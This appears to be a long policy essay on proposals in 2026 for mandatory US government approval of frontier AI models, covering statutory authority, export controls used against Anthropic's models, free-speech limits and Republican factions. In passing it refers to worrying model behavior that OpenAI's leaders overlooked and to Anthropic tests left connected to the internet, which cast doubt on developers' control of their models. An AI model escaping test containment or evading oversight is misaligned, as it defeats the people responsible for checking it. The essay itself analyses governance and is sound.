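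Miles Brundage also wants outside scrutiny, but of companies more than of individual models. He is a former senior adviser at OpenAI and now runs an institute that promotes independent auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) sets out how third parties could assess safety and security practices at the leading AI companies. In an April episode of the Lawfare podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed the case for shifting attention from models to the organizations that build them. These arguments predate the Humans First letter to Trump, but they bear on any plan to judge models one at a time.

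The events of the summer give Brundage's approach considerable support. OpenAI's leaders missed the significance of behavior that one of their teams had noticed, and a misconfiguration left Anthropic's tests connected to the internet. Examining the finished models would not have revealed either failure, but good audits of the companies might have caught both. An auditor's report does not stop a release, however. If a well-run company's new model is still too dangerous, somebody needs the power to block it, and Brundage's approach would allow an official to have that power.

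### Mandatory testing without a veto

Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before public release and recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to release them. The developer would also publish CAISI's findings along with its own response. If CAISI missed a deadline, the release could go ahead. The requirement would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, and OpenAI does not say who would decide when it did.

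Khan describes the result as close to "a well-funded government red team", a group of officials who test a system for weaknesses by attacking it, with a duty to publish what they find. She sees merit in this because no single official could censor a company's product, and a developer that ignored a public warning would risk its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit. She thinks the approach is workable for ordinary harms but weak for the worst ones, since a lawsuit cannot undo a biological attack.

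She also criticizes the deadline, because it would be most likely to let developers release untested models when CAISI was busiest. She proposes giving officials a limited extension when they run out of time. That seems like an easy improvement, and it would delay developers by only a few weeks.

Anthropic's design goes further, but the options it lists would still let a developer release a model without waiting for the agency's permission. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, compares the design with aircraft inspection by the FAA, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, but an aircraft manufacturer must wait for the FAA's certificate. Under Anthropic's design, the agency could step in if the developer had skipped a required step, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time, or if the developer's or evaluator's assessment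 found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could then seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. One of the suggested safeguards would require the agency to go to court for these measures.

This looks more like how the United States regulates cars. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and regulators can order a recall if they find a defect, although Sexton lists cars among the products that the government vets before they reach the public. A recall works fairly well for a car or for a model on a company's own servers, but not for a model whose weights have been published.

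Another suggested safeguard would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. That would protect companies from a hostile administration, which Anthropic had good reason to want in 2026. But if government scientists found a serious danger in classified tests that a qualified, independent evaluator had missed, they could not stop the release. Humans First wanted an official with the power to stop it. That official could also block a release for a bad reason, so the veto would need a published standard and a quick appeal, neither of which the May letter requested.

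## Whether a president can require approval without Congress

A president probably can't require approval without Congress, at least in the form the signatories wanted. An executive order binds federal agencies, but a president needs a statute to bind private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. President Harry Truman ran into this limit in 1952, when he ordered his commerce secretary to take over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power.

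No statute sets up licensing for AI models. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that a mandatory permit system without plausible statutory backing would be "immediately frustrated by the courts". It adds that even a Supreme Court majority sympathetic to Trump would not rush to approve new controls on a huge industry if those controls had no arguable basis in law. A president could still try to stretch an older statute, most obviously the Defense Production Act or the laws on emergency economic powers, federal purchasing and export controls. The administration used export controls on June 12, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

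### The Defense Production Act

Biden relied on this 1950 law to make developers report their safety tests. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the law's powers fall under three titles. Title I lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize federal contracts. Title III offers loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII contains various other powers, and The Conference Board notes that these include ordering assessments of the country's industrial base. A reporting rule like Biden's fits best under Title VII, since officials generally need information from companies to assess an industry.

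But reporting does not stop a release. Under Title I, a president could perhaps go further and make a developer accept a federal testing contract and complete it before serving other customers. That would come close to the mandatory testing in the May letter, but it would not let the president block the release after the tests.

To use Title I, the president must also find that a material is "scarce and critical" and that the military cannot get enough of it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Computing power might qualify, but a model is a poor fit because its developer can copy it at almost no cost. Congress wrote the law to get more goods to the government, but a president who required approval would be using it to keep a product from everyone else.

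The law is also temporary. Most of its powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension in its text for a stopgap funding law. Trump signed that law before the deadline, but its funding runs only until December 11, according to the American Public Power Association. A bill to renew the powers until 2031 would limit Title I to declared emergencies and disasters.

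### Emergency economic powers

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat can block dealings in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury Department uses this power to impose sanctions, and those on Russia already cover some cloud services. The act therefore looks promising as a way to require approval of AI models, which most people use through the cloud.

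Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* nevertheless argues that these emergency powers are a weaker basis than export law. The Berman Amendment forbids the president to use them against "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify. An existing emergency order on information technology doesn't help much either, because its drafters had imports from foreign adversaries in mind, and a release by Anthropic is not an import and does not come from a foreign adversary.

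The courts have also become less willing to accept broad readings of this law. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that it did not authorize Trump's tariffs. Requiring a license to release models to American customers would have even less support in its text, which requires some foreign interest in the transaction.

Mark and Scher think emergency legislation might let the government restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency. However, approval before release is meant to apply long before an emergency occurs. A president could declare the next generation of models an emergency, but he would have to renew that claim for as long as the approval system lasted.

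### Federal purchasing

A president has the most freedom when the government is the customer. He could refuse to buy from any developer that released a model without approval, much as Brad Carson proposed in May. The framework in Trump's June 2 order is voluntary, but *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) warns developers that staying out may make it harder to win federal contracts. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* adds that a company might gain more commercially from being a "trusted partner" of the government than it loses by handing over its models early.

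Just Security suggests that the largest developers may even welcome such an arrangement, because a partnership with the White House helps them keep out smaller competitors. If so, a president could get a good deal of cooperation without the power to compel it.

By June, Anthropic had lost the government as a customer, and the Pentagon had labeled it a supply chain risk. It was the first American company to receive that label, according to the R Street Institute. Despite this pressure, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. Three days later, the administration turned to export controls.

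### How a rule about foreigners can stop a release at home

Export controls may restrict transfers of AI technology "to foreign countries and people" (Cremean, 2026), including foreign nationals living in the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, an engineer in California who gives controlled technology to a colleague from India is treated as exporting it to India, unless the colleague is a permanent resident.

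The Commerce Department can also act quickly by sending a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that it needs a license for a certain kind of export. The letter can be secret, and it takes effect without the public comment period that new federal rules normally require. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) identifies the June letter as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

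The letter did not mention American users. It reached them in four steps:

1. Commerce required a license before any foreign national, in any country, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5.
2. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its users were foreign nationals.
3. Violations of export law can bring civil and criminal penalties, so guessing was risky.
4. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

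Commerce therefore never had to claim authority over sales to Americans. But a developer that checked every user's nationality and residence could keep serving Americans while it waited for a license, and the government would lose most of its control over the domestic release.

#### What exactly is the export?

The weights are the easiest part of a model to control because they are the technology itself. But they stay on the company's servers when a customer uses the model, so a rule about weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that such a rule might lock out some of the researchers who were needed to fix the problem.

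The government could instead call the model's answers exports. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers some answers, such as those that help someone build controlled hacking software. But as the Harvard essay says, Commerce's letter restricted the models as a whole. It did not single out any type of answer or specify which controlled items the answers would help someone make.

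Ordinary use of a model is the hardest to fit under the export rules. A user types a question and gets a reply, but never sees the weights, architecture or code. The Harvard essay argues that this is not a "release" of technology, which the deemed-export rule requires. Commerce wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

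Commerce could reasonably reply that a foreign laboratory can put an enormous number of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese companies do this. But people can also reconstruct a program's source code, with a lot of effort, from the version a computer runs, and the deemed-export rule leaves that version out. The comparison isn't perfect, since distillation may be far easier. Still, the House passed a bill in January that would extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many of its members doubted the existing law went that far.

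Commerce's letter restricted foreign nationals from every country, although the rule it cited covers military-intelligence uses only in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Commerce also cited its power to set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. This seems the better argument, but that power still applies only to exports.

Rozenshtein gives one of the more generous readings of the government's powers, calling the legal framework "facially plausible". But he thought it far from clear that remote use was an export. He was writing on June 15, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. Others are more doubtful. The Cato Institute (2026) quotes two lawyers, Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, who had called export rules "ill-suited" to systems that produce unlimited answers for potentially anonymous users. On June 23 the company Legion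 Legaltech sued, arguing that neither the statute nor the regulations treat cloud access as a release.

Even a weak legal theory can let a president delay one model for a while. Anthropic obeyed within hours, before any judge could have ruled, and Congress has exempted export decisions from most of the ordinary procedures for challenging a federal agency. Such a theory is much less useful for a permanent system in which companies apply, take a known test and receive a decision.

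Export controls are even weaker against open-weight models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks they can work only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. The regulations also exempt software already in wide circulation. Commerce would therefore have to learn about a model and act before its developer published it.

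### Would courts accept an old statute?

A president would face the major questions doctrine whichever law he chose. Courts applying this doctrine expect clear permission from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used it to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from relying on an old, rarely used provision to push the whole electricity industry away from coal.

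Mark and Scher conclude that the doctrine, together with other principles of administrative law, means Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could approve or reject models. That seems right for the system the signatories had in mind, which would let officials hold back the main products of some of the country's most valuable companies. The government would argue that judges usually defer to presidents on national security. That argument is fairly strong for restricting foreigners' access to one company's models for a few weeks, but much weaker for setting up a permanent office to license every frontier release in the United States.

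### Model weights and free speech

Even if Congress gave the president this authority, an approval requirement would still have to comply with the First Amendment. Whether a model counts as speech is unsettled, and the best-known precedent is about encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption program and a paper describing it. Export restrictions meant he needed the State Department's permission, which the department refused for both, according to Lawfare. A district court sided with him and held that source code is speech.

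On appeal, the judges distinguished source code, which people read, from object code, which only instructs a machine. The case set no binding precedent, and other appeals courts have since said that code can be both expressive and functional.

Mark and Scher apply this distinction to the parts of a model. The First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss. It probably does not protect weights, since nobody communicates ideas by exchanging billions of numbers that even specialists cannot interpret. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect a model's answers as the speech of the person using it, not as the model's own.

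The advocacy group TechFreedom also considers AI outputs protected speech, and argues that most current proposals to regulate them would fail the strictest constitutional test. Its examples include bans on AI companions for minors and on expert advice from AI. These rules depend on the content of a model's output, so they are easier to challenge than a rule against releasing a model that can take over a computer network. An approval office would have its weakest legal case if it held back a model over risks to elections, one of the dangers listed in the May letter.

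Approval before release also resembles a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before anyone has heard it. Courts almost always reject such bans. Mark and Scher think courts would probably uphold model approval as a milder, administrative kind of restraint if developers had enough procedural protection. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for approving films because the censors did not have to decide quickly and filmmakers could not get a prompt ruling from a judge. The system described in the May letter is similar, since the letter contains no request for a deadline or an appeal.

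The argument is most serious for open-weight models, because publishing weights looks more like ordinary publishing than selling a service does. In *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) sees only a "narrow path" for federal rules on these models after a series of Supreme Court decisions. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for courts to decide whether weights are speech. This is sensible, since the protections would be a small burden compared with losing the whole system in court.

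Developers may also have a property claim. The Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property, and according to another Lawfare article, this requirement could become a significant barrier to many AI proposals. It is unclear whether the rule covers intellectual property, and courts have been reluctant to apply it to patents.

### What Congress would have to pass

To give the signatories what they asked for, and to have a reasonable chance in court, an act would need at least these provisions:

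- **A ban with an exception.** The act would forbid companies to deploy a covered model without approval, and would say so explicitly, which should satisfy the major questions doctrine.
- **A defined scope.** Congress would settle what the May letter left open: which agency decides, which models it covers and what counts as deployment.
- **Grounds for refusal.** These should be dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or help with biological weapons. An official who could refuse a model for its opinions would invite a First Amendment challenge.
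- **A fair procedure.** Besides a deadline, written reasons and quick court review, Mark and Scher think the law should state what a developer is entitled to and from what moment, because the right to due process depends on it.
- **Penalties and money.** The act would punish unapproved releases and pay for the agency's staff.

The act would apply directly to releases inside the United States, so officials would no longer need to use a rule about foreigners to regulate releases to American users. Its threshold could also be public. RUSI contrasts the classified threshold in Trump's June order with the European Union's AI Act, whose published articles specify when officials may demand documents and evaluate a general-purpose model.

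Rozenshtein finds the June letter at least legally plausible, but he also wants Congress to act if the federal government intends to switch frontier models on and off. He asks for "meaningful standards and a defined process". Congress could write the ban, the grounds for refusal and the right of appeal into the statute, and let the agency revise the tests as models improve.

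## The administration's light-touch policy and the case against approval

Trump also had political reasons to refuse the signatories' request. By May 2026 his administration had spent sixteen months removing AI rules, and an approval system would have been stricter than any AI rule Biden had imposed.

### Removing federal rules

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, and signed a replacement three days later. The new order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with that policy, and to produce an action plan within 180 days.

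David Sacks, science adviser Michael Kratsios and acting national security adviser Marco Rubio signed the White House document *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. The plan calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It recommends that agencies look for rules to repeal and that officials review the Federal Trade Commission's Biden-era investigations for legal theories that might burden AI companies. A passage on open-weight models says that whether and how to release a model, open or closed, is "fundamentally up to the developer". The May letter's signatories asked Trump to give up that principle for the most powerful models.

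The plan did warn that frontier models might soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and in biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and it gave CAISI the job of evaluating them "in partnership with frontier AI developers". So the administration had accepted testing ten months before the letter. It left testing voluntary for AI developers, though it was willing to make some other safety rules compulsory. Laboratories with federal research money would have to order synthetic genetic material from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and the plan called for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".

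### Who shaped the policy

Sacks was Trump's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency. Sriram Krishnan, the senior policy adviser on AI, had been a partner at Marc Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz. Andreessen pressed for faster AI development mostly from outside the government.

By mid-2026 the two officials had stepped back. According to The Daily Signal, Sacks gave up his post in March because he was a special government employee, who could serve only 130 days. He became co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, which also included Andreessen, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. He kept his influence, and CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still called him a top Trump adviser in September, when he said that fears about AI were "becoming a panic".

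Krishnan announced in June that he would leave at the end of the month. According to The Next Web's *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*, he had helped broker the early-access agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. At least one leading accelerationist had therefore worked on testing models before release.

Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council continued their approach inside the White House, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). But influence was moving to people with other responsibilities, such as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. In October, a new task force on "super intelligence" still had to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions", Curi reported in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026).

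### The 2025 fight over state AI laws

Trump's supporters first split openly over AI in the summer of 2025. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas wanted a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to give Congress time to write national rules. The R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, had proposed such a moratorium the year before, and House Republicans put it into the budget bill that Trump called the "One Big Beautiful Bill". Sacks and Kratsios supported it. It was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

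Opposition grew only after the bill had passed the House. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia admitted that she had voted for it without knowing it contained the moratorium. Seventeen Republican governors also objected. Their letter, quoted in Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, endorsed Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" but rejected a provision that "takes away states' powers to protect our citizens".

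On Sunday, June 29, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, one of the moratorium's main Republican critics, reached a compromise with Cruz. The ban would last five years and spare state laws on child safety and on the use of creators' likenesses. That night the legal research group LawAI found that the text might not protect those laws, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*

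Nguyen recounts the next day in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*. On Monday morning Mike Davis, a lawyer with close ties to Trump's circle, asked Bannon for the first hour of *War Room* to attack the deal. By Davis's count, 3,000 listeners contacted their senators 9,000 times. Bannon phoned Blackburn to promise his audience's support if she backed out, while Davis urged the White House to keep Trump from endorsing the moratorium. Blackburn dropped the compromise that evening and filed an amendment to remove the moratorium entirely. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 at about four on Tuesday morning.

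Bannon called the result "our Lexington and Concord against AI". Republican staffers and technology lobbyists credited him and Davis, but Blackburn's office disputed that he had talked her out of the deal, and the LawAI analysis gave her a good reason to drop it anyway. The margin also overstates Republican opposition to the moratorium, which had probably failed once Blackburn and three other Republicans sided with the Democrats. Most of the remaining Republicans kept supporting it until the early morning and gave up when Trump stayed silent.

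The vote is also weak evidence of support for the government approval of AI models that Humans First later wanted. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, an essay on the vote, found that opponents talked about children, copyright and states' rights, and that fears of catastrophe had essentially nothing to do with their opposition. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator who campaigned against the moratorium, told Woolf that she wanted Texas to remain "a light touch regulation state". A governor who wanted Washington to leave his state's AI laws alone had no obvious reason to want a federal office approving AI models.

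### From Congress to the courts

The administration and its allies tried again in November, this time through a defense bill. "A 50-state patchwork is a startup killer," Andreessen wrote in a post quoted on the blog intuitivefred888 (2025). Florida Governor Ron DeSantis replied that overriding state laws "takes away our sovereignty". UnHerd (2025) listed Bannon, DeSantis and California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, among the opponents.

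On December 11 Trump acted without Congress. His order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and went after state laws in several ways:

- The attorney general would set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department would list "onerous" state laws within 90 days, and states on the list would lose some federal broadband money.
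- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure rule for AI models that overrides state rules.
- Trump's advisers would draft a law for Congress that preempts conflicting state laws, but leaves alone those on child safety, data centers and the states' own use of AI.

The exemptions in the last item applied only to the proposed law. The order did not bar the task force from suing over a child safety law.

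Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force on January 9, 2026, in the memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). In April the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Musk's xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, the only state law that Trump's order had named. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quotes Sacks's view that no law should make AI models "alter truthful output to comply with DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

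The policy was therefore light on companies and fairly heavy on states. Conservative free-market groups largely approved. When the White House published its framework for legislation in March, Independent Women (2026) published a letter of support from signers including Americans for Prosperity, Grover Norquist of Americans for Tax Reform, and Nathan Leamer, who soon attacked Kremer.

In January, the Daily Signal's White House correspondent told Steve Bannon that four coalitions were competing for Trump's attention on AI, and that three of them were united against the fourth, Andreessen's accelerationists (Perrotta, 2026, *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House's AI Divide With Steve Bannon*).

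The administration itself then split over Mythos. In May Kevin Hassett suggested FDA-style licensing. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, answered that Trump was not "in the business of picking winners and losers", Kahn reported. Some conservatives thought officials were abandoning the light-touch policy in a panic. The letter reached Trump during this dispute, when most of the arguments against it were already circulating.

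### The case against approval

Much of the public case against approval came from two conservative groups. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) responded on May 7 to the first reports that the White House was considering reviews of AI models before release. Turner Loesel works for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. *Taxpayer Watchdog Responds to New AI Executive Order* (Taxpayers Protection Alliance, 2026) contains a June 2 statement by David McGarry, the group's research director.

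Loesel and McGarry object to giving officials a veto, but neither opposes testing as such. Loesel likes the idea of developers giving CAISI any model with significantly new abilities a few weeks before release, so that the government can prepare. McGarry accepts that cybersecurity is a "pressing interest" of the federal government.

#### Delay and the race with China

Trump argued most often that the United States is racing China and that approval would slow it down. Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, reports Sacks's estimate that America leads by only six to nine months. By that estimate, a 90-day review would take up a third to a half of the lead, and a 30-day review a ninth to a sixth.

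This calculation equates a delayed release with delayed research. A developer can keep training its next model while officials examine the last one, and the testers would have access to the new model throughout. Releasing a model also helps China to some extent, since Chinese hackers can use it and Chinese laboratories can distill it. A review would mainly delay sales, which could still slow research if a company needs the revenue to pay for computing power.

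How much delay matters depends on the goal of the AI race with China. Krishnan defined that goal in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) as getting most of the world to use American chips, models and applications. By this definition delay is a serious problem, because a company that sells late may lose foreign customers for good. But the administration's decision in June to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models worked against that goal more directly than a month of testing would have. If the race is mainly about military and intelligence capability, public release matters much less.

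McGarry is more concerned about how delay harms Americans. He thinks approval would have held back AI "as surely as the FDA's approval process impedes the development of new medicines". *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, says the FDA approved 46 new drugs in 2025, about as many as ten years earlier, although the number of drugs in testing had risen from around 11,000 a year before the pandemic to more than 14,000.

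Those numbers do not show that the FDA is at fault, because a drug has to work before anyone can approve it and a larger pipeline may contain more failures. But the incentive problem behind McGarry's comparison is real, and it would probably make an AI office too cautious. An official who approves a dangerous model will be blamed for what it does, while nobody can name the patients or businesses that a blocked model would have helped.

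Bannon would accept some excess caution. He has called AI "the most dangerous technology in the history of mankind", according to The Standard. Even if he and Sacks agreed on how many months a review delays a model and how quickly China catches up, they would probably disagree about how many months of lead to give up for a smaller chance of disaster, because that depends on their priorities.

#### From voluntary review to licensing

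Sacks told Trump in May that even voluntary testing would become licensing in practice. This was hardly an objection for the signatories, who wanted licensing. It matters more to people like McGarry, who could accept voluntary tests but asked how "voluntary" they would really be.

Loesel's evidence comes from China, where the government began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022. A year later it required public generative AI services to pass a security assessment and register before launch. Loesel says regulators then began withholding approval until they were satisfied that a model respected "core socialist values", which turned registration into a license.

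China's registry was compulsory from the beginning, and the Chinese government already censored the press and faced no independent courts, so China's example is weak evidence of where voluntary testing leads in the United States.

American events support the prediction better. The June 2 order explicitly says it does not authorize mandatory licensing, as the law firm Taft notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Ten days later, Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, which Axios described as "effectively creating a licensing regime."

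Sacks was right that something like licensing would arrive, but he seems to have been wrong about how. Lutnick relied on export law and could have sent the same letter if no company had ever agreed to testing, so rejecting the voluntary framework would not have protected developers from him. A supporter of formal approval could add that Anthropic would have fared better under a published standard with a right of appeal than it did with a sudden letter. McGarry proposes that Congress pass a single framework "favorable to innovation", which would also give companies some certainty.

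#### The next administration

Loesel mainly worries that any checkpoint built now "will inevitably become a tool of political power" for whoever inherits it. Sacks was similarly concerned that a later president could easily make the voluntary procedure mandatory. The argument is well suited to Trump's supporters, who might trust him with a veto but would dread a Democrat using it.

Kremer responded to doubts about Trump by vouching for his character, telling AFP, "I know his heart and soul is with the American people." Her assurance does not address how later presidents would use the power to approve AI models.

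A better reply is that a Democratic president who wanted to review AI models in 2029 could start from nothing, whatever Trump did in 2026. Biden created his reporting rule without a predecessor's example, and Trump abolished it in a day. But starting from nothing would take longer than taking over an existing office, which comes with trained staff, secure computers and companies that are used to obeying it. A new president could put all of that to a different use within weeks.

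Legislation strengthens this objection because the next administration could not easily undo a law, which is why Brad Carson wanted one and what Loesel fears. But it also weakens the objection, because a president acting alone could not rewrite the law's grounds for refusing a model. "Inevitably" is too strong a word for a power limited in this way, though it is fair for one that rests on an executive order.

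#### Control of speech

Requiring approval gives officials leverage, because a company earns nothing from a finished model until they approve it. Loesel imagines officials first asking for proof that a model will not help anyone build a cyberweapon, then some years later asking a developer to "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy on X".

The Trump administration's record makes this easier to believe. In the Action Plan, it proposed to buy AI models only from developers who keep them "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". It also told the government's standards agency to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. Officials can defend both steps as the government's choice about its own purchases and publications. But somebody has to decide what counts as bias, and a Democratic administration would decide differently.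 Being denied approval would also hurt a developer more than losing a federal contract, because it would block sales to every customer, not only the government.

There were also signs of political pressure on the testers. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had recently asked staff at the testing office, by then called CAISSI, to report informally to one of its own offices. The report shows how little separates the testers from the president's political staff, though it does not show that anyone altered a test result.

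Allowing the government to refuse approval only over dangerous capabilities would remove the crudest form of censorship. But a nervous developer could still soften its model's answers on political subjects before applying, without being asked.

Populists also care about free speech, but they expect the companies to be the censors. Davis told Nguyen that "AI oligarchs" want to "cancel conservatives", and Blackburn gave the treatment of conservatives as one reason for rejecting the moratorium. The two factions disagree about who threatens free speech more, which is partly a factual question, and the answer may change with each election.

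#### Large companies and open-weight models

Vice President JD Vance said in Paris in February 2025 that onerous regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents". A rich company can afford lawyers, safety reports and three months without sales, while a new one may run out of money waiting for approval. Conditional approval would not work for open-weight developers, whose models the Action Plan values partly because start-ups can use them without depending on a large supplier.

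A high threshold would address much of this. Carson's and Anthropic's proposals would both have exempted small developers, and most start-ups use frontier models rather than build them. Andreessen's complaint about a "startup killer" was about 50 different sets of state rules, which a single federal approval process would avoid if it replaced them. A high threshold would do less to help a well-funded newcomer that wants to publish a frontier model's weights.

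Large companies also seem to disagree about which rules would help them, so it is hard to tell from their behavior whom regulation favors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the voluntary testing in the May draft, as one would expect from Vance's argument. But Meta and Microsoft had lobbied for a ban on state AI laws, and Zuckerberg joined Sacks in lobbying against the draft.

Approval might entrench the people the signatories distrust. After the 2025 vote, Bannon told Nguyen that he was not against AI, only against "completely unregulated AI driven by four people". He named Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Musk and Sacks. Three of them run companies that could easily afford an approval process. Kremer told Transformer that Big Tech had "bought off everybody in Washington DC". If she is even partly right, the companies would also try to buy influence over the officials who approve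 models. She believes popular pressure can beat their money, and the 2025 vote is some evidence for that. But it is much harder to get people to call in about a technical decision inside an agency than about a Senate vote, which is public and held on a known date.

### What the factions value

Better evidence could narrow several of these disagreements, most importantly the one over how dangerous the models are. In September Trump called the claim that superintelligent AI might threaten human existence a hoax, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*. Sacks said the same month that safety was up to developers. Both men spoke after the summer's break-ins, which had cast doubt on developers' ability to control their own tests.

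No amount of evidence would settle some other disagreements. Many religious conservatives object to advanced AI itself. Brendan Steinhauser told Woolf that the crux on the right is "man's place in the cosmos", since people who believe that God made them in his image do not want a machine to supersede them. An approval office that checks models for hacking and bioweapons risks would have no reason to refuse one on those grounds. Sacks and Andreessen, by contrast, see a more capable model as good almost by definition and think a rule that delays it needs a strong justification.

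The factions also disagree about whose power to fear. Loesel worries about the damage a government can do once companies need its permission, while Bannon worries about a handful of unelected executives. American conservatives have long distrusted government power more than corporate power, so the letter was an odd one to come from the right. Neither side is consistent about the authority of the states. Sacks and his allies wanted Washington to override state laws in the name of less regulation, while Bannon defended the states' right to regulate in 2025 and asked for a federal veto in 2026.

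Americans for Prosperity, which supported the light-touch framework in March, and Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI agree more readily about secrecy. In September, both signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which asked the White House to publish its arrangements for frontier models.

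## From the postponed draft to the order signed on June 2

By the time Humans First wrote to Trump on May 15, the White House had already moved away from mandatory approval. The idea's best-known supporter there was Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council. On May 6, he said officials were studying an order under which new models would be released only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

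Susie Wiles answered the same day from a new account on X, as Bloomberg's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won't Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026) reported. After her line about winners and losers, she wrote that the administration's one goal was to get "the best and safest tech" out rapidly "to defeat any and all threats". The Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026) took this to mean that FDA-style approval was unlikely. Trump used nearly the same sentence in the first section of the order he signed four weeks later, promising "the best and most secure technology" against "any and all threats". Either Wiles was quoting a draft or the drafters later borrowed from her.

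On May 8, Bloomberg's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) reported that the planned order would not require government approval.

Some officials still wanted more. According to The Daily Signal's *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*, one group wanted to make review a condition of government contracts, much as Brad Carson had proposed, and another wanted mandatory vetting of every new model. TechCentral.ie counts Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth among the "AI hawks", who feared that people would abuse the technology or it would end up in China. It places Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in a middle camp, whose plan for companies to show the government new models voluntarily became the draft.

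### Treasury, Commerce or the intelligence agencies

Officials also fought over who would be in charge. Kahn, citing the *Washington Post*, writes that the Commerce Department wanted to keep leading testing through CAISI, while the intelligence agencies wanted the job. Meanwhile, Bessent was running much of the response to Mythos. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, writes that soon after Anthropic announced the model, Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting about it.

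The Treasury was an odd choice to lead technical work. NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) usually handle serious software flaws. In *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, an industry source told Axios that nobody could see what expertise the Treasury had. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* offers two reasons for the choice: the need to protect banks and Bessent's dealings with AI developers.

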